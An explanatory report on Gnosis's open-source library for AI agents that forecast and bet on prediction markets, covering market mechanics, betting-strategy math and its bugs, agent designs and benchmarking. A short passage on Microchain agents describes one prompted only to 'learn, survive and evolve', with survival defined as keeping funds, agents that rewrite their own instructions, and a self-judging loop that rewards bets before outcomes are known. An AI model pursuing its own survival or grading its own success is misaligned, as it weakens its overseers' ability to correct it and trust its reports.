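# Gnosis's prediction-market-agent-tooling: a Python library for AI agents that forecast and bet

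## What the library is and why Gnosis built it

Prediction-market-agent-tooling is an open-source Python library from Gnosis, a blockchain company, for writing programs, called agents, that forecast events and bet on their forecasts. A typical agent asks a language model a question such as "Will the central bank cut rates in March?", compares the probability it returns with the price on a betting site, and buys if the gap is large enough. The library fetches open questions, places bets and tracks the resulting positions. Its page on PyPI, the Python package index, lists three uses: benchmarking agents against the crowd's forecasts, deploying them with their own funds, and monitoring how they perform afterwards.

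Gnosis keeps its own agents in a separate repository, prediction-market-agent (the agent repository), which dates from January 2024. Gnosis (2024) describes it as a way to explore different frameworks for building AI agents, with betting as the example task. These agents call the library whenever they need to access a market, so their gains or losses may come from their models, prompts or research as easily as from the library. Developers can also install the library alone and write a new agent in a few lines. The example on PyPI picks its answer at random.

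### How a prediction market works

A prediction market trades contracts that pay out depending on how a question is resolved. A yes-or-no question has two contracts, called outcome tokens. The Yes token pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, and the No token does the reverse. Suppose Yes costs 60 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 75% expects a Yes token to pay 75 cents on average, so they buy it, which pushes its price up. Someone who puts the chance at 50% buys No instead, which pushes the price of Yes down. The price settles when nobody with money to spend sees a reason to trade, so people read a price of 60 cents as a probability of 60%.

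That reading is only approximate, because fees and thin trading distort it. Money in a bet also earns no interest until the question is resolved, so traders may pay less than 95 cents for a 95% chance of receiving a dollar in a year. Venky's *Omen 2.0* (2024), a plan for a new website for Gnosis's market Omen, included one remedy: a market that takes bets in sDAI, a token that paid 8 to 10% interest at the time.

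Omen takes its answers from Reality.eth, a service where people post an answer with a deposit and others can challenge it by posting a larger one. Kleros, a crowdsourced arbitration service, can settle disputes. If a question is ruled invalid, every outcome gets the same payout, which is 50 cents a token on a yes-or-no question. A commenter pointed out this equal payout in the forum discussion of Venky, Leonardo and Diogo's *GIP-113* (2024), a funding request for the same website. An agent that paid 80 cents for a Yes token can therefore lose money on a badly worded question even if the event happened.

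### Omen, Manifold, Polymarket and others

Omen runs on Gnosis Chain, Gnosis's own blockchain, and takes bets in cryptocurrency. Traders bet against an automated market maker, a pool of outcome tokens priced by a formula. An agent doesn't have to wait for someone to take the other side, but if the pool is small, even a modest bet moves the price a lot. Polymarket also uses cryptocurrency and is far larger. It matches buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of standing offers, so how much an agent can bet depends on what other traders are offering. Manifold uses play money, so it is a cheap place to test an agent, but results there are weaker evidence that the agent could earn real money.

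Metaculus is a forecasting site where people submit probabilities and receive scores rather than buying tokens. Seer is a newer market that uses the same Gnosis token contracts as Omen and Polymarket. It was still in development in September 2024.

The library's table on PyPI lists benchmarking, deployment and monitoring for Manifold and Omen, and only benchmarking for Polymarket. But the launch command in the agent repository accepts all three markets, as well as Metaculus. The table may be old, since it still lists Omen as "AIOmen", the name of a website that Gnosis has since replaced.

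### Accuracy, base rates and the Brier score

The simplest way to judge a forecaster is accuracy, the share of resolved questions on which the outcome it thought most likely came true. Accuracy can mislead when the base rate, the share of questions of a given kind that resolve Yes, is low, because a forecaster can then get a respectable accuracy by always answering No. The Brier score is harder to game. It is the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), so lower is better. A forecaster who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

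Take ten questions of which three resolve Yes, a base rate of 30%:

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 30% every time | 70% | 0.21 |
| Answers 5% every time | 70% | 0.27 |
| Answers 80% on the three Yes questions, 10% on four of the No questions and 60% on the other three | 70% | 0.12 |

All three have the same accuracy, but only the last has learned anything about individual questions. The second scores worse than a forecaster that always answers 50%, because it is penalized heavily for its confidence on the three questions it misses. The library's monitoring tools have reported a Brier score since version 0.5.0, according to the release notes in Safety's *Prediction-market-agent-tooling*. Neither accuracy nor the Brier score shows whether an agent makes money, because that depends on the price it paid, and an agent earns nothing from a good forecast that the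 market price already reflects.

### Why Gnosis wanted agents in its markets

Gnosis explained why it wanted AI agents to trade on prediction markets in July 2024, when it announced Gnosis AI, a team inside its research arm, Gnosis Labs. Coinspeaker's *Gnosis Launches New Division Gnosis AI* (2024) reported the launch on 30 July. Gnosis argued that prices give good probabilities if a market has enough money in it to be worth a trader's time and enough traders who act on good estimates. It acknowledged that prediction markets held only a fraction of the money found in other branches of blockchain finance, but said the missing ingredient was "rational market participants". It saw language-model agents as a natural source of them, because a prediction market provides the defined task and the reward for doing it well that an agent needs. Gnosis described a flywheel in which accurate prices would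 draw in people who wanted the forecasts, their money would make the markets deeper, and deeper markets would attract more agents.

The weak point is the step from more agents to better prices. An agent improves a price only if it adds information or judgement that the price doesn't already reflect. Fifty agents that use the same language model and read the same search results may add little more than one agent would. *Omen 2.0* describes GnosisDAO, the body of token holders that controls Gnosis's treasury, as the provider of liquidity for the markets that AI agents created. An agent's winnings in such a market come from that subsidy or from other bettors, many of them also agents. This is a sensible way to start a market and a good test bed, but it leaves open whether outsiders would ever pay for the forecasts, as the flywheel requires.

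Gnosis also had a commercial reason. It wanted Gnosis Chain to become the default blockchain for AI agents, and betting agents generate transactions whether or not they forecast well. By the following summer, its argument relied more on how much work agents can do. Gnosis' *The Rise of AI Agents in Prediction Markets* (2025) stresses that agents can watch thousands of markets around the clock, propose new questions and provide the initial liquidity themselves.

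### From Omen to Presagio

Gnosis began in 2015 as a prediction-market platform and built Omen. It later passed Omen to DXdao, another organisation that token holders govern by vote. DXdao gave it low priority, and by Venky's account active development ended in 2022. But the contracts stayed on the blockchain, so anyone could build a new website that used them.

Gnosis AI and Olas, a project for autonomous software agents formerly called Autonolas, put up a copy of Omen's site under the name AIOmen and used it to test markets in which agents did the betting. The two had worked together before. *Gnosis and Autonolas*, a post on Gnosis's forum, describes a joint design in which some agents trade and others, called mechs, sell them services. It presents betting agents as the concrete result of the partnership.

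In March 2024, a team that had built the exchange Swapr started work on Presagio, a replacement for Omen's website. Presagio has a new interface but uses Omen's original contracts, so a bet placed on Presagio is a bet on Omen. The team's main idea was to show users what each agent had researched, which model it used, and how often it was right. A Gnosis AI developer wrote on the forum that Gnosis AI had moved to Presagio when the original website went down, and praised the code and the team's quick replies.

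### The grant request

On 26 September 2024, Venky, Leonardo and Diogo asked GnosisDAO to fund Presagio. They requested 400,000 WXDAI (a token pegged to the dollar), 600 GNO (GnosisDAO's voting token) and control of the name omen.eth. They had already finished the first of four milestones and most of the second. Each was priced at $100,000, so half of the dollar sum was for work that was finished or mostly finished. The third milestone, priced at $120,000, mattered most for anyone studying the agents. It would link each agent's bet to the research, model and confidence behind it, and add a leaderboard.

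Commenters on the forum liked the idea but criticized the terms. One attacked the team's record with earlier grants from DXdao. Venky answered that DXdao's community had divided that money among three teams, and he listed products his own team had since launched. Another commenter asked why anybody would choose Presagio over Polymarket, and noted that the promised 500% growth in transactions would mean little if the starting point was ten a day. Venky replied that an early product needs users before revenue and that marketing would come later, but this did not really address the concern, which was the flywheel problem again.

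Participants complained most persistently about ownership. Several wanted GnosisDAO to receive a stake or a share of future profits if it financed the site. The team kept the rights to the website until its first full version and called any commitment premature. In a detailed comment late in the discussion, one commenter objected to paying for any finished work and recommended instalments tied to results.

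The most technical objection concerned Omen's ageing contracts. A commenter feared that Seer would overtake them, that developers would then add Seer to Gnosis's agent library, and that most of the work on Presagio would be wasted. The Gnosis AI developer conceded that the contracts could be better but thought there was more to gain from working on the agents and the website for now. Gnosis AI had meanwhile deployed another contract where agents would upload their predicted probabilities and reasoning. This is useful because a bet alone shows only which side an agent took and how much it staked.

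It is unclear whether the request succeeded, because no vote result or record of payment has been found. Under Gnosis's rules for GnosisDAO, a proposal moves from the forum to a vote on the website Snapshot, where it needs at least 75,000 GNO in favour. GnosisDAO's governance summaries for October and November 2024 cover GIP-112, GIP-114, GIP-115 and GIP-116, but not GIP-113. GnosisDAO's *Year in Review* for 2024 counts 27 proposals on the forum and 24 that reached a vote, without naming the three that did not. GIP-113 may well be one of them. However, Gnosis wrote in July 2025 that Presagio was "backed by" GIP-113, which suggests that the request succeeded.

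### Where the project stands

The library is licensed under the GNU Lesser General Public License, version 3, which lets others use it in their own software, including commercial products, provided they share changes to the library itself. The newest release on PyPI is 0.69.31. Developers were evidently still working on the library in December 2025. When Good First Issue's listing for *gnosis/prediction-market-agent-tooling* was updated on 14 December, the code had last changed four days earlier, and 112 issues were open at the time.

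The team behind the library was small. In *GIP-128 Should GnosisDAO fund Gnosis Ltd with $30m/ year?* (2025), Gnosis co-founder Friederike Ernst asked GnosisDAO in July 2025 to fund the company for twelve months. The proposed budget gave Gnosis Labs, which included Gnosis AI, $0.4m, or 1.3% of the total, all of it for staff. Ernst defended the item as a way to grow AI activity on Gnosis Chain, and said the team was also working on documentation and might turn to customer-service automation. A critic on the forum listed AI agents among the many things Gnosis was attempting at once. The budget passed narrowly, with 76,800 GNO in favour, 1,800 above the threshold, and almost none against (Goverland, *GIP-128 Should GnosisDAO fund Gnosis Ltd with $30m/ year?*). That month, Gnosis AI also had a talk on its forecasting research, *AI agents on prediction markets* (2025), at the Ethereum conference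 EthCC.

A year later, Gnosis's report on the second quarter of 2026 covered payments, the Gnosis App, the blockchain and marketing, but did not mention Gnosis AI, Omen, Presagio or betting agents (Gnosis, 2026). The staff cuts it announced fell on the Gnosis App team. In GIP-154, its next budget request, the company requested $15m for the year from September 2026, half the previous sum (Alea Research, *Daily Digest*, 2026). While voting was still open in August, DefiLlama showed 99.98% support on a low turnout. Even if the proposal passed, Gnosis would have half as much to spend, and a small research team is easy to cut, but it is not publicly known whether Gnosis cut this one.

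In August 2026 GnosisDAO voted to turn Gnosis Chain, where Omen's contracts run, into a network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. According to The Defiant's *Gnosis Chain to abandon its validator set and settle to Ethereum*, the vote approved a direction but left the technical design for later, so the effects on an old application such as Omen are hard to predict.

It is therefore unclear whether Gnosis still runs its own betting agents in late 2026. GnosisDAO is still interested in prediction markets, though. In February 2026 it approved a nine-month trial of markets that estimate how each proposal would affect the price of GNO. The trial came from an outside team, Futarchy Labs, and kas.eth proposed it in *GIP-145*.

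## How an agent turns a question into a bet

The developer supplies a forecast, and the library handles nearly everything else: finding a question, choosing a side, sizing the bet and sending the transaction. Gnosis' *Deploy Module*, the reference documentation for this code, shows the source code for each step, so anyone can work out what an agent will do with a given forecast and price.

### Three base classes

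The code has three base classes, which developers extend to make their own agents. DeployableAgent is the most general. It can load data at the start and repeat a run at a set interval, but its subclasses define what each run does. DeployablePredictionAgent adds the steps for fetching questions, filtering them, forecasting and storing the forecasts. By default it works only with Metaculus, where agents submit forecasts without betting. DeployableTraderAgent adds betting and works with Omen, Manifold, Polymarket and Seer.

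To build a betting agent, a developer extends DeployableTraderAgent and writes one function, answer_binary_market, which takes a market and returns the probability of Yes, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a written reason. The complete example in Gnosis' *Quickstart Guide* flips a coin, returns a probability of 1 or 0 with a confidence of 0.5, and gives the coin flip as its reason. A serious agent would replace the coin flip with research and a call to a language model, and could keep the rest of the code unchanged. For questions with more than two outcomes, the developer writes a similar function that returns a probability for each outcome.

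The same agent can run on different sites because the library describes every market in one format, a class called AgentMarket. According to Gnosis' *Markets Module*, the class includes the question, the outcomes, their prices, the closing time and the fees. Each site has its own version of the class, with its own code for buying and selling.

### One run, step by step

A trader agent's run goes as follows:

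1. The agent checks that it can pay transaction fees and redeems its winnings, which Omen doesn't pay out automatically.
2. It fetches up to 1,000 open markets, soonest to close first.
3. It takes the first market and checks that it could afford the largest bet its strategy allows, plus 1%. If not, the run stops with an error.
4. It applies the filters described below and skips the market if it fails any of them.
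5. It calls the developer's function. If the function returns no answer, the agent moves on to the next market.
6. A betting strategy converts the answer into a target position, meaning the amount the agent should hold of each outcome token. The library compares the target with what the agent already holds and lists the purchases and sales needed.
7. The agent checks again that the market is open, because forecasting takes time and the people who funded the pool can withdraw their money at any moment. Then it trades.
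8. It stores the forecast and the trades.

By default, the agent stops after one market, so most of the 1,000 are needed only if the earlier ones fail the filters. A market counts towards the limit once the agent has forecast it, even if no bet follows. Developers can raise the limit, change the order or switch off trading. With trading off, the agent still forecasts and calculates its bets but doesn't send them.

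Starting with the markets that close soonest gives quick results and ties up money only briefly. It also leads agents to questions that other traders have had the longest to act on.

### The filters

The first filter skips any market on which the agent has bet in the past 24 hours. A developer can instead spread bets over a market's lifetime. For example, with a maximum of five trades, an agent would wait two days between bets on a ten-day market. The last two filters check whether the question is predictable and whether it is valid. The predictability check comes late because it calls a paid OpenAI model. The validity check matters on Omen, where every outcome of an invalid question gets the same payout. Developers can turn off the validity check.

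Another filter, which applies only to Manifold, appears to contain a mistake. It is meant to exclude markets with a probability below 1% or above 99%, but it compares the numbers 1 and 99 with a probability on a scale from 0 to 1. No probability on that scale is above 1, so the filter as documented would reject every Manifold market. An agent that replaces the standard filters, as the library's coin-flip example does, avoids the problem.

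### What a bet costs

On Omen, the price depends on the tokens in the automated market maker's pool. If the pool holds y Yes tokens and n No tokens, a Yes token costs n/(y + n), so the scarcer token is more expensive.

Suppose a trader stakes b dollars on Yes. The market maker turns the money into b Yes tokens and b No tokens and adds them to the pool. It then gives the trader enough Yes tokens to bring the product of the two quantities back to its old value, yn. The pool now has n + b No tokens, so it must keep yn/(n + b) Yes tokens, and before fees the trader receives

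y + b − yn/(n + b)

In a pool with ten tokens of each kind, a Yes token starts at 50 cents. A $1 stake buys 11 − 100/11 = 1.91 Yes tokens, at an average price of 52.4 cents. The average price is 4.8% above the quoted price, a difference called the price impact.

The average price simplifies to (n + b)/(y + n + b). A $5 stake in the same pool pays 15/25, or 60 cents a token. An agent that puts the chance of Yes at 60% would expect no profit from that bet, although the market quoted 50 cents beforehand. In a pool with 100 tokens of each kind, a $1 stake has a price impact of only 0.5%.

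### Likeliest outcome or best value

The default strategy bets on the outcome the agent thinks is most likely, regardless of its price. For example, if an agent forecasts 60% for Yes and the market price is 80 cents, it still buys Yes. It pays 80 cents for something it values at 60 cents, so it expects to lose 25% of its stake.

The stakes are tiny, which limits losses. The target position is what the agent already holds in the market plus the smallest bet the site allows. An agent that keeps its view adds a little each time it returns to the market, and one that changes its mind moves the whole position to the other side. The guide *max accuracy*, written for users of the agent repository, recommends such strategies for tournaments and benchmarking, but warns that they may earn less than strategies designed for profit.

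MaxExpectedValueBettingStrategy takes the price into account. It divides the agent's probability for each outcome by the market's and bets on the outcome with the highest ratio. In the same example, the ratios are 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for Yes and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for No, so it buys No. If the agent's probabilities are right, it doubles its money on average, although it loses the bet 60% of the time.

On a yes-or-no question, an agent following this rule buys Yes if its forecast is above the price and No if it is below. The rule sets no minimum gap, so an agent that forecasts 51% against a price of 50% will bet, though a 2% fee would wipe out its expected gain. The stake is the same whether the gap is one percentage point or forty, and the calculation ignores how the bet itself moves the price. The guide *max expected value* acknowledges that a constant stake gives no built-in protection against ruin.

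### Kelly betting

Kelly betting bases the stake on the size of the bettor's advantage. *Kelly criterion and fractional Kelly strategy for non-mutually exclusive bets* (Jacot and Mochkovitch, 2023) describes it as maximizing the expected logarithmic growth of capital. Logarithms matter because gains and losses multiply over a series of bets. If an agent is right 60% of the time, can always buy at 50 cents, and stakes everything each time, its expected wealth grows by 20% per bet, but it has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets.

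To find the Kelly stake, let p be the agent's probability, m a fixed market price and s the share of its wealth that it bets. The stake buys s/m tokens for each dollar of wealth. If the agent wins, each dollar becomes 1 − s + s/m, and if it loses, each dollar becomes 1 − s. The agent should choose s to maximize

p log(1 − s + s/m) + (1 − p) log(1 − s)

Setting the derivative to zero gives s = (p − m)/(1 − m). With p = 0.6 and m = 0.5, the agent should bet 20% of its wealth.

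In a small pool the agent should bet less, because its own purchase raises the price. If the agent has $1 and the pool has ten tokens of each kind, staking b dollars leaves it with 1 + 10b/(10 + b) dollars if it wins and 1 − b if it loses. The best stake is then about 18 cents before fees.

### How the library calculates the stake

The library has two Kelly functions, both printed in Gnosis' *Tools Module*. The KellyBettingStrategy class calls get_kelly_bet_full for yes-or-no questions and get_kelly_bet_simplified for questions with more outcomes. Both functions depart from the textbook formula in ways that affect how much an agent bets and sometimes which side it takes.

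The simplified function assumes that the bet doesn't move the price. It multiplies the gap between the forecast, p, and the price, m, by the agent's confidence, then divides by the odds, (1 − m)/m. The Kelly formula instead divides the expected profit per dollar staked, (p − m)/m, by the odds, so the function returns the correct stake multiplied by the price. With a forecast of 60%, a price of 50 cents and full confidence, it bets 10% of the bankroll, while the Kelly formula gives 20%. At a price of 10 cents, it bets a tenth of the correct amount. The error makes agents bet too little, which is safer than betting too much.

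On questions with several outcomes, the strategy first considers the outcome the agent thinks is most likely. If that outcome is overpriced, the strategy buys the first other outcome on the list without checking whether it is good value.

The full function allows for price impact and fees. Gnosis took it from a trading agent published by Valory, a company that develops Olas. With full confidence, a forecast of 60% and $1 to bet in the ten-and-ten pool, it stakes about 19 cents, close to the best stake of 18 cents. But it wrongly multiplies the agent's probability by its confidence and treats the result as the forecast. A forecast of 60% with a confidence of 0.5 becomes 30%, so at a price of 50 cents the agent bets 37 cents on No, although its original forecast favors Yes. With the same forecast and price, any confidence below 0.83 would make the agent bet on the wrong side.

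Multiplying the probability by the confidence makes some sense for an agent like the coin flipper, which forecasts an outcome as certain and reports its uncertainty in a separate confidence value. A forecast of 100% with a confidence of 0.5 becomes 50%, which is right for a coin. But a forecast of 60% already includes the agent's uncertainty about the event. If the agent is also unsure of its estimate, the natural correction is to move the estimate towards the market price. The simplified function in effect does this, because confidence there can shrink the gap between the estimate and the price but not reverse it.

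The full function also gets the stake wrong when it bets against the most likely outcome. It calculates a stake on that outcome and, if the result is negative, drops the minus sign and stakes the same amount on the other one. In a deep pool with full confidence, a forecast p and a price m give a stake of (m − p)/(1 − m), but the correct stake on the other side is (m − p)/m. With a forecast of 60% for Yes and a price of 80 cents, the agent would bet its entire limit on No instead of a quarter of it. The stake is too large whenever the forecast and the price favour the same outcome but the price implies a higher probability, which must happen often.

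Like the default strategy, MaxAccuracyWithKellyScaledBetsStrategy always bets on the most likely outcome. It sets the stake with the Kelly formula as if the forecast were certain, so the stake varies with the agent's confidence instead of its probability. When confidence is below the market price, the same missing minus sign makes the stake grow as confidence falls.

The table applies each rule to the same example. The agent forecasts a 60% chance of Yes with full confidence and can bet up to $1. The pool holds 4 Yes and 16 No tokens, so Yes costs 80 cents. The calculations exclude fees.

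| Rule | Side | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes | Smallest bet allowed |
| Expected value | No | Fixed by the developer |
| Textbook Kelly, with price impact | No | 23 cents |
| Simplified Kelly function | No | 5 cents |
| Full Kelly function | No | 65 cents |
| Forecast treated as certain | Yes | $1 |

These figures are calculated from the documented formulas, not taken from live agents' bets. According to the guide *betting strategies*, later versions replace KellyBettingStrategy with separate classes for yes-or-no questions and for questions with more than two outcomes. Gnosis may have corrected some of the errors when it made that change.

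### The maximum bet

Both functions calculate the stake as a share of the maximum bet, whereas the Kelly formula uses a share of the agent's whole wealth. Agents in the repository usually set the maximum with a helper function that takes 95% of the balance and then applies a floor and a ceiling, typically a few dollars. An agent with $200 and a ceiling of $5 therefore sizes its bets as if it owned $5. If the Kelly share is 20%, it bets $1, or 0.5% of its money.

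This limits the damage from the errors above, since an agent that bets its entire limit by mistake loses only $5. But the agent also gives up most of the growth that Kelly betting is meant to deliver, because its profits don't compound once its balance passes the ceiling and its bets stop growing.

### The price-impact cap and the halt on certain losses

Developers can also cap the price impact. The library searches for the stake at which the impact would equal the cap, and the agent bets that amount or the Kelly stake, whichever is smaller. The guide *kelly betting* calls a cap of 10% very conservative and 70% very aggressive, and lists agent settings ranging from 6.8% to 138%.

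The loosest of these caps barely limit bets. In the ten-and-ten pool, a 10% cap allows a stake of $2.22, but a 70% cap allows almost $47, far more than the agents' usual maximum bets. The price impact is also limited because the average price can't exceed a dollar. A token that starts at 60 cents can rise by at most 67%, so a 70% cap never applies to it. Another flaw is that the documented code always measures the impact of buying the most likely outcome, even if the agent is about to buy the other one.

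As a last check before each purchase, the library calculates how many tokens the stake would buy. If those tokens would pay out no more than the stake even if the agent were right, the library raises an error and halts the run. This can't happen in an Omen pool without fees, because each token costs less than a dollar. With a 2% fee, it happens once the average price before the fee reaches 98 cents. The check doesn't stop bets that lose on average, such as buying Yes at 80 cents on a forecast of 60%.

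### Betting on Polymarket

Polymarket has no pool, so the library reports a pool size of zero and the full Kelly function returns a stake of zero. According to *kelly betting*, agents fall back to tiny bets on markets other than Omen because full Kelly betting doesn't yet work properly there. One agent's code in *betting strategies*, for example, uses full Kelly betting on Omen and the default strategy everywhere else.

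The default and expected-value strategies and the simplified Kelly formula need only a quoted price, so they can run on an order book. None of them can estimate how far a bet would move the price. To do that, the library would have to add up the offers at each price until they covered the stake, but its documented price functions fetch only one buying price and one selling price for each token, without the quantities on offer. This will seldom matter for a bet of a few dollars on a busy market, but an agent would need new code to use Polymarket's greater depth for larger bets.

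The library also leaves out many Polymarket questions. It keeps only yes-or-no markets, and by default drops those that belong to a larger group, such as a set of markets on the candidates in an election. A question like "Will any other Republican Politician win the 2024 US Presidential Election?" makes no sense to an agent that can't see which politicians are already in the group.

The library's support for trading on Polymarket is less clear. The code for trader agents accepts Polymarket, despite the table on PyPI, but this only lets a run begin. The purchase depends on the Polymarket version of AgentMarket. Example code for a later version buys Polymarket tokens with USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, so agents can probably trade there. Even so, an agent that follows the repository's usual pattern would place only the smallest bets on Polymarket.

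## The agents and how they were tested before betting

Gnosis listed 21 agents that the launch command in the agent repository accepted in April 2025, and counted more than 60 in a later overview. Many are the same program with a different model or stake. The larger differences are in how the agents reach a probability. Some search the web and ask a model for a probability, some first break the question into parts, and some choose their own actions.

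### Controls

The coin-flip agent does no research, so its record shows what an agent wins or loses by chance and fees alone. Developers built the known-outcome agent in early 2024 to find Omen markets that were still open after the answer was known, according to Ecosyste.ms' *gnosis/prediction-market-agent issues and pull requests*. If its searches work, it should be right almost every time without forecasting anything.

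Other agents that search the web also get such questions, especially because trader agents start with the markets that close soonest. Some of their correct answers probably come from news articles that already report the outcome.

Another agent tests what a model can do without any research. It asks GPT-4o whether the event will happen and reads the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. According to *Specialized agents*, part of a guide that reproduces the repository's code, the agent then rescales them to add up to one, so 30% for "Yes" and 10% for "No" become a forecast of 75%.

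### How a prophet agent makes a forecast

Prophet agents use Prediction Prophet, an open-source research program from the developer group Agentcoin. The main version runs on GPT-4o, in the release of August 2024. agentcoinorg's *Prediction Prophet* explains the method with the question "Will Twitter implement a new misinformation policy before the 2024 elections?", and *Prophet agents* gives the settings:

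1. The model writes search queries about the question, ranks them and keeps the most relevant. The default limit is five.
2. Tavily, a search service for AI programs, runs each query.
3. The program downloads the pages it finds, from at least five sites by default, and reduces them to plain text.
4. It cuts the text into chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together.
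5. For each query, it picks out the chunks with the closest embeddings and combines them into a report.
6. A second instance of GPT-4o reads the report and returns a probability, a confidence and a written reason.

The research step uses a temperature of 0.7 and the forecasting step uses a temperature of 0. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, so at 0 the same report should produce nearly the same forecast each time. The searches, and therefore the report, can still vary.

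The repository's simplest research agent is called the advanced agent. As *Research agents* documents, it searches Google for the question, takes up to five results and cuts each page to 10,000 characters. It then gives GPT-4o-mini a short prompt containing the date, the question and this text, and asks for a probability and a confidence, "separated by space, nothing else". It attaches the same written reason to every forecast: "I asked Google and LLM to do it!" This would not help a site such as Presagio, which is meant to show users the thinking behind each bet.

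The advanced agent also discards search results from Manifold, presumably so that it can't copy the crowd's forecast, but it doesn't filter out pages from Polymarket or Metaculus.

Agents also differ in how much of the question they read. The prophet agent for questions with several outcomes passes the model only the question and the list of outcomes. The version for Metaculus tournaments also passes the description, the fine print and the resolution criteria, which often decide a close case.

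### Agents with other research methods

The "think thoroughly" agent began as a request in early 2024 to make one agent think harder about its question. It breaks the question into parts, looks for similar markets in a database of Omen questions, searches the web, weighs the evidence on each side and adjusts its confidence to the quality of the evidence. This is expensive, so it handles one market per run, while the main prophet agent handles four. A second version keeps the reasoning but takes its research from Prediction Prophet.

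An agent can estimate a base rate from similar markets that have already resolved. If it sees the prices of similar markets that are still open, it may just be copying the crowd's opinion.

Another agent uses GPT Researcher, an open-source program that writes reports with citations, for its research. GPT-4o then makes the forecast using Prediction Prophet's final step. The main prophet agent uses the same forecasting step and model family, so comparing the two agents is a fair test of the research method.

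The Olas agent follows the research method of Olas, a Gnosis partner, again with one model call for research and one for the forecast. According to *Prophet agents*, the agent uses embeddings to find similar past markets and forecasts.

### Microchain agents

Unlike a prophet agent, which follows the same steps every time, a Microchain agent gets a list of functions, such as checking its balance, searching the web or buying Yes tokens, and the model selects which one to call next. This repeats for up to 50 rounds, using GPT-4o by default, according to *Microchain agents*.

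Gnosis' *Introducing the General Agent* describes two starting prompts. One tells the model that it is a trader on prediction markets, and the other tells it only to learn, survive and evolve. Gnosis Labs' *Creating a new function for the general agent* defines survival as holding more than zero xDAI, the dollar-pegged currency of Gnosis Chain.

Gnosis found it remarkable that the agent with the vaguer prompt placed a bet within ten rounds. This is evidence that the model can work out what its functions are for, but not that its bets are good. Each run cost roughly $0.25 in model fees, which Gnosis left out when discussing whether the agent could support itself. An agent that expects to gain 5% on its bets would have to stake $5 per run to cover those fees.

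Four versions can rewrite their own instructions. They start from a minimal "just born" prompt, revise it during each run and load the revised prompt on the next. *Microchain Agent*, the reference page for this code, describes versions 0, 1 and 2 identically, so comparing them would show how much three copies can differ by chance. Version 3 uses the open model Llama 3.1, but it stops after ten rounds because its hosting service accepts only 4,096 tokens (word fragments) at a time. If it did worse than the others, the shorter run might be the reason.

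Another version sets its own goals. A model proposes a goal, the agent pursues it, and a model judges the result and stores the verdict for next time. In the *Microchain agents* example, the goal is a profitable bet on US politics. The judge records a success as soon as the agent buys shares at 40% that it estimates should be priced at 70%, before anyone knows the outcome. An agent that learns from such verdicts will become more confident in its own estimates whether or not they are right.

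### Helpers and arbitrage

Several programs in the repository support the markets and trading agents but don't make forecasts. One copies questions from Manifold and Polymarket to Omen, another challenges wrong answers on Reality.eth, and a third sends warnings over Slack when an agent loses money. A social media agent posts on Twitter and Farcaster about recent bets. Gnosis described it as one trader agent's public relations representative and external memory.

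Copying questions from other sites makes forecasting skill harder to test, because an agent can find the original page and repeat the price listed there.

The arbitrage agent bets on pairs of markets whose prices contradict each other. It returns 50% for every question because its arbitrage logic is in the trading step, so its stored forecasts don't belong in an accuracy table. *Specialized agents* gives an example with two markets, on whether bitcoin will be above or below $50,000 on a given day, where Yes costs 60 cents and 45 cents respectively. In the example, the agent buys both Yes tokens for $1.05, but only one of them can pay a dollar. Buying both No tokens for 95 cents would be profitable. The mistake may be only in the example.

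### Versions that differ in one setting

Comparing two agents says little if they differ in model, research and stakes all at once. A few pairs come closer to a controlled comparison:

| Versions | What differs | What the documented settings share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and DeepSeek Chat | Model | Kelly betting, $1 to $5 maximum bet, 70% price-impact cap |
| GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Model | Prediction Prophet research, tiny bets |
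| GPT-4o and GPT-4o B | B runs up to three searches and reads at least three sites, instead of five of each | Model |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o C | C holds its bets until the question resolves | Model and research |
| GPT Researcher and its highest-liquidity version | Choice of markets, number per run and time between bets | Model, research and betting rule |

The other prophet agents have different betting limits. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent can bet up to $4.77 with a 63% cap on price impact, and the o1 agent up to $4 with a 41.8% cap. Their accuracy can still be compared, but their profits partly reflect the bet sizes. The odd figures suggest that Gnosis tuned these limits on past bets. If so, profits over the period of those bets would make the agents look better than they are.

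The agent named after o1-preview now runs on o3, and the one named after o1-mini runs on o4-mini, so a long record under either name may combine results from two models. *Prophet agents* calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet the best performer but gives no scores. Every model it names dates from 2025 or earlier, and current models are far stronger.

Even the matched pairs give an imperfect comparison when they bet live, because the two agents may reach a market at different hours and the first to bet changes the price for the second. Running both on the same fixed list of questions avoids both problems.

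### The benchmarking module

The library's benchmarking module tests agents before they bet. *Benchmarker* describes the inputs as a list of markets and a list of agents. The module collects every agent's forecast on every question, saves the answers so that a repeat run can reuse them, and writes a report comparing the agents side by side. Developers can add their own measures. An agent may decline a question, and the report includes the share of questions each agent considered answerable and the share it answered.

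The source code reproduced in *Benchmark Module* includes two baselines. RandomAgent picks a random probability between 0 and 1. FixedAgent always gives the same answer, Yes or No, with full certainty. The always-No version matters most because it shows how accurate an agent could be from a low base rate of Yes outcomes alone.

Both baselines are easy to beat on the Brier score. If three questions in ten resolve Yes, RandomAgent would average 0.33 and the always-No agent 0.30, both worse than answering 50% every time. A developer who wants a harder baseline could add an agent that always forecasts the base rate.

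The report includes the mean squared error, accuracy, precision, recall, average confidence, and the share of forecasts within 5, 10 and 20 percentage points of the reference probability. It also shows whether an agent's confidence correlates with its errors, which matters because the library's betting formulas use confidence to set stakes.

Cost and time per forecast appear beside the scores. The module lists GPT-4 Turbo at one cent per 1,000 tokens read and three cents per 1,000 written, so a forecast that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500 costs 11.5 cents. The same forecast costs about half a cent on GPT-3.5. The cost counter appears to cover only OpenAI's models, so it would leave out search fees and calls to Claude.

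### Scores that reward agreement with the crowd

The PyPI page describes the module as a comparison with the "wisdom of the crowd", and the code measures error as the gap between the agent's probability and the market's. Suppose a market stands at 80%, an agent forecasts 50%, and the event doesn't happen. The agent's squared error against the outcome is 0.25, and the crowd's is 0.64. But if the developer ran the benchmark while the market was open, the agent's squared error is 0.09, and an agent that copied the market price has an error of zero.

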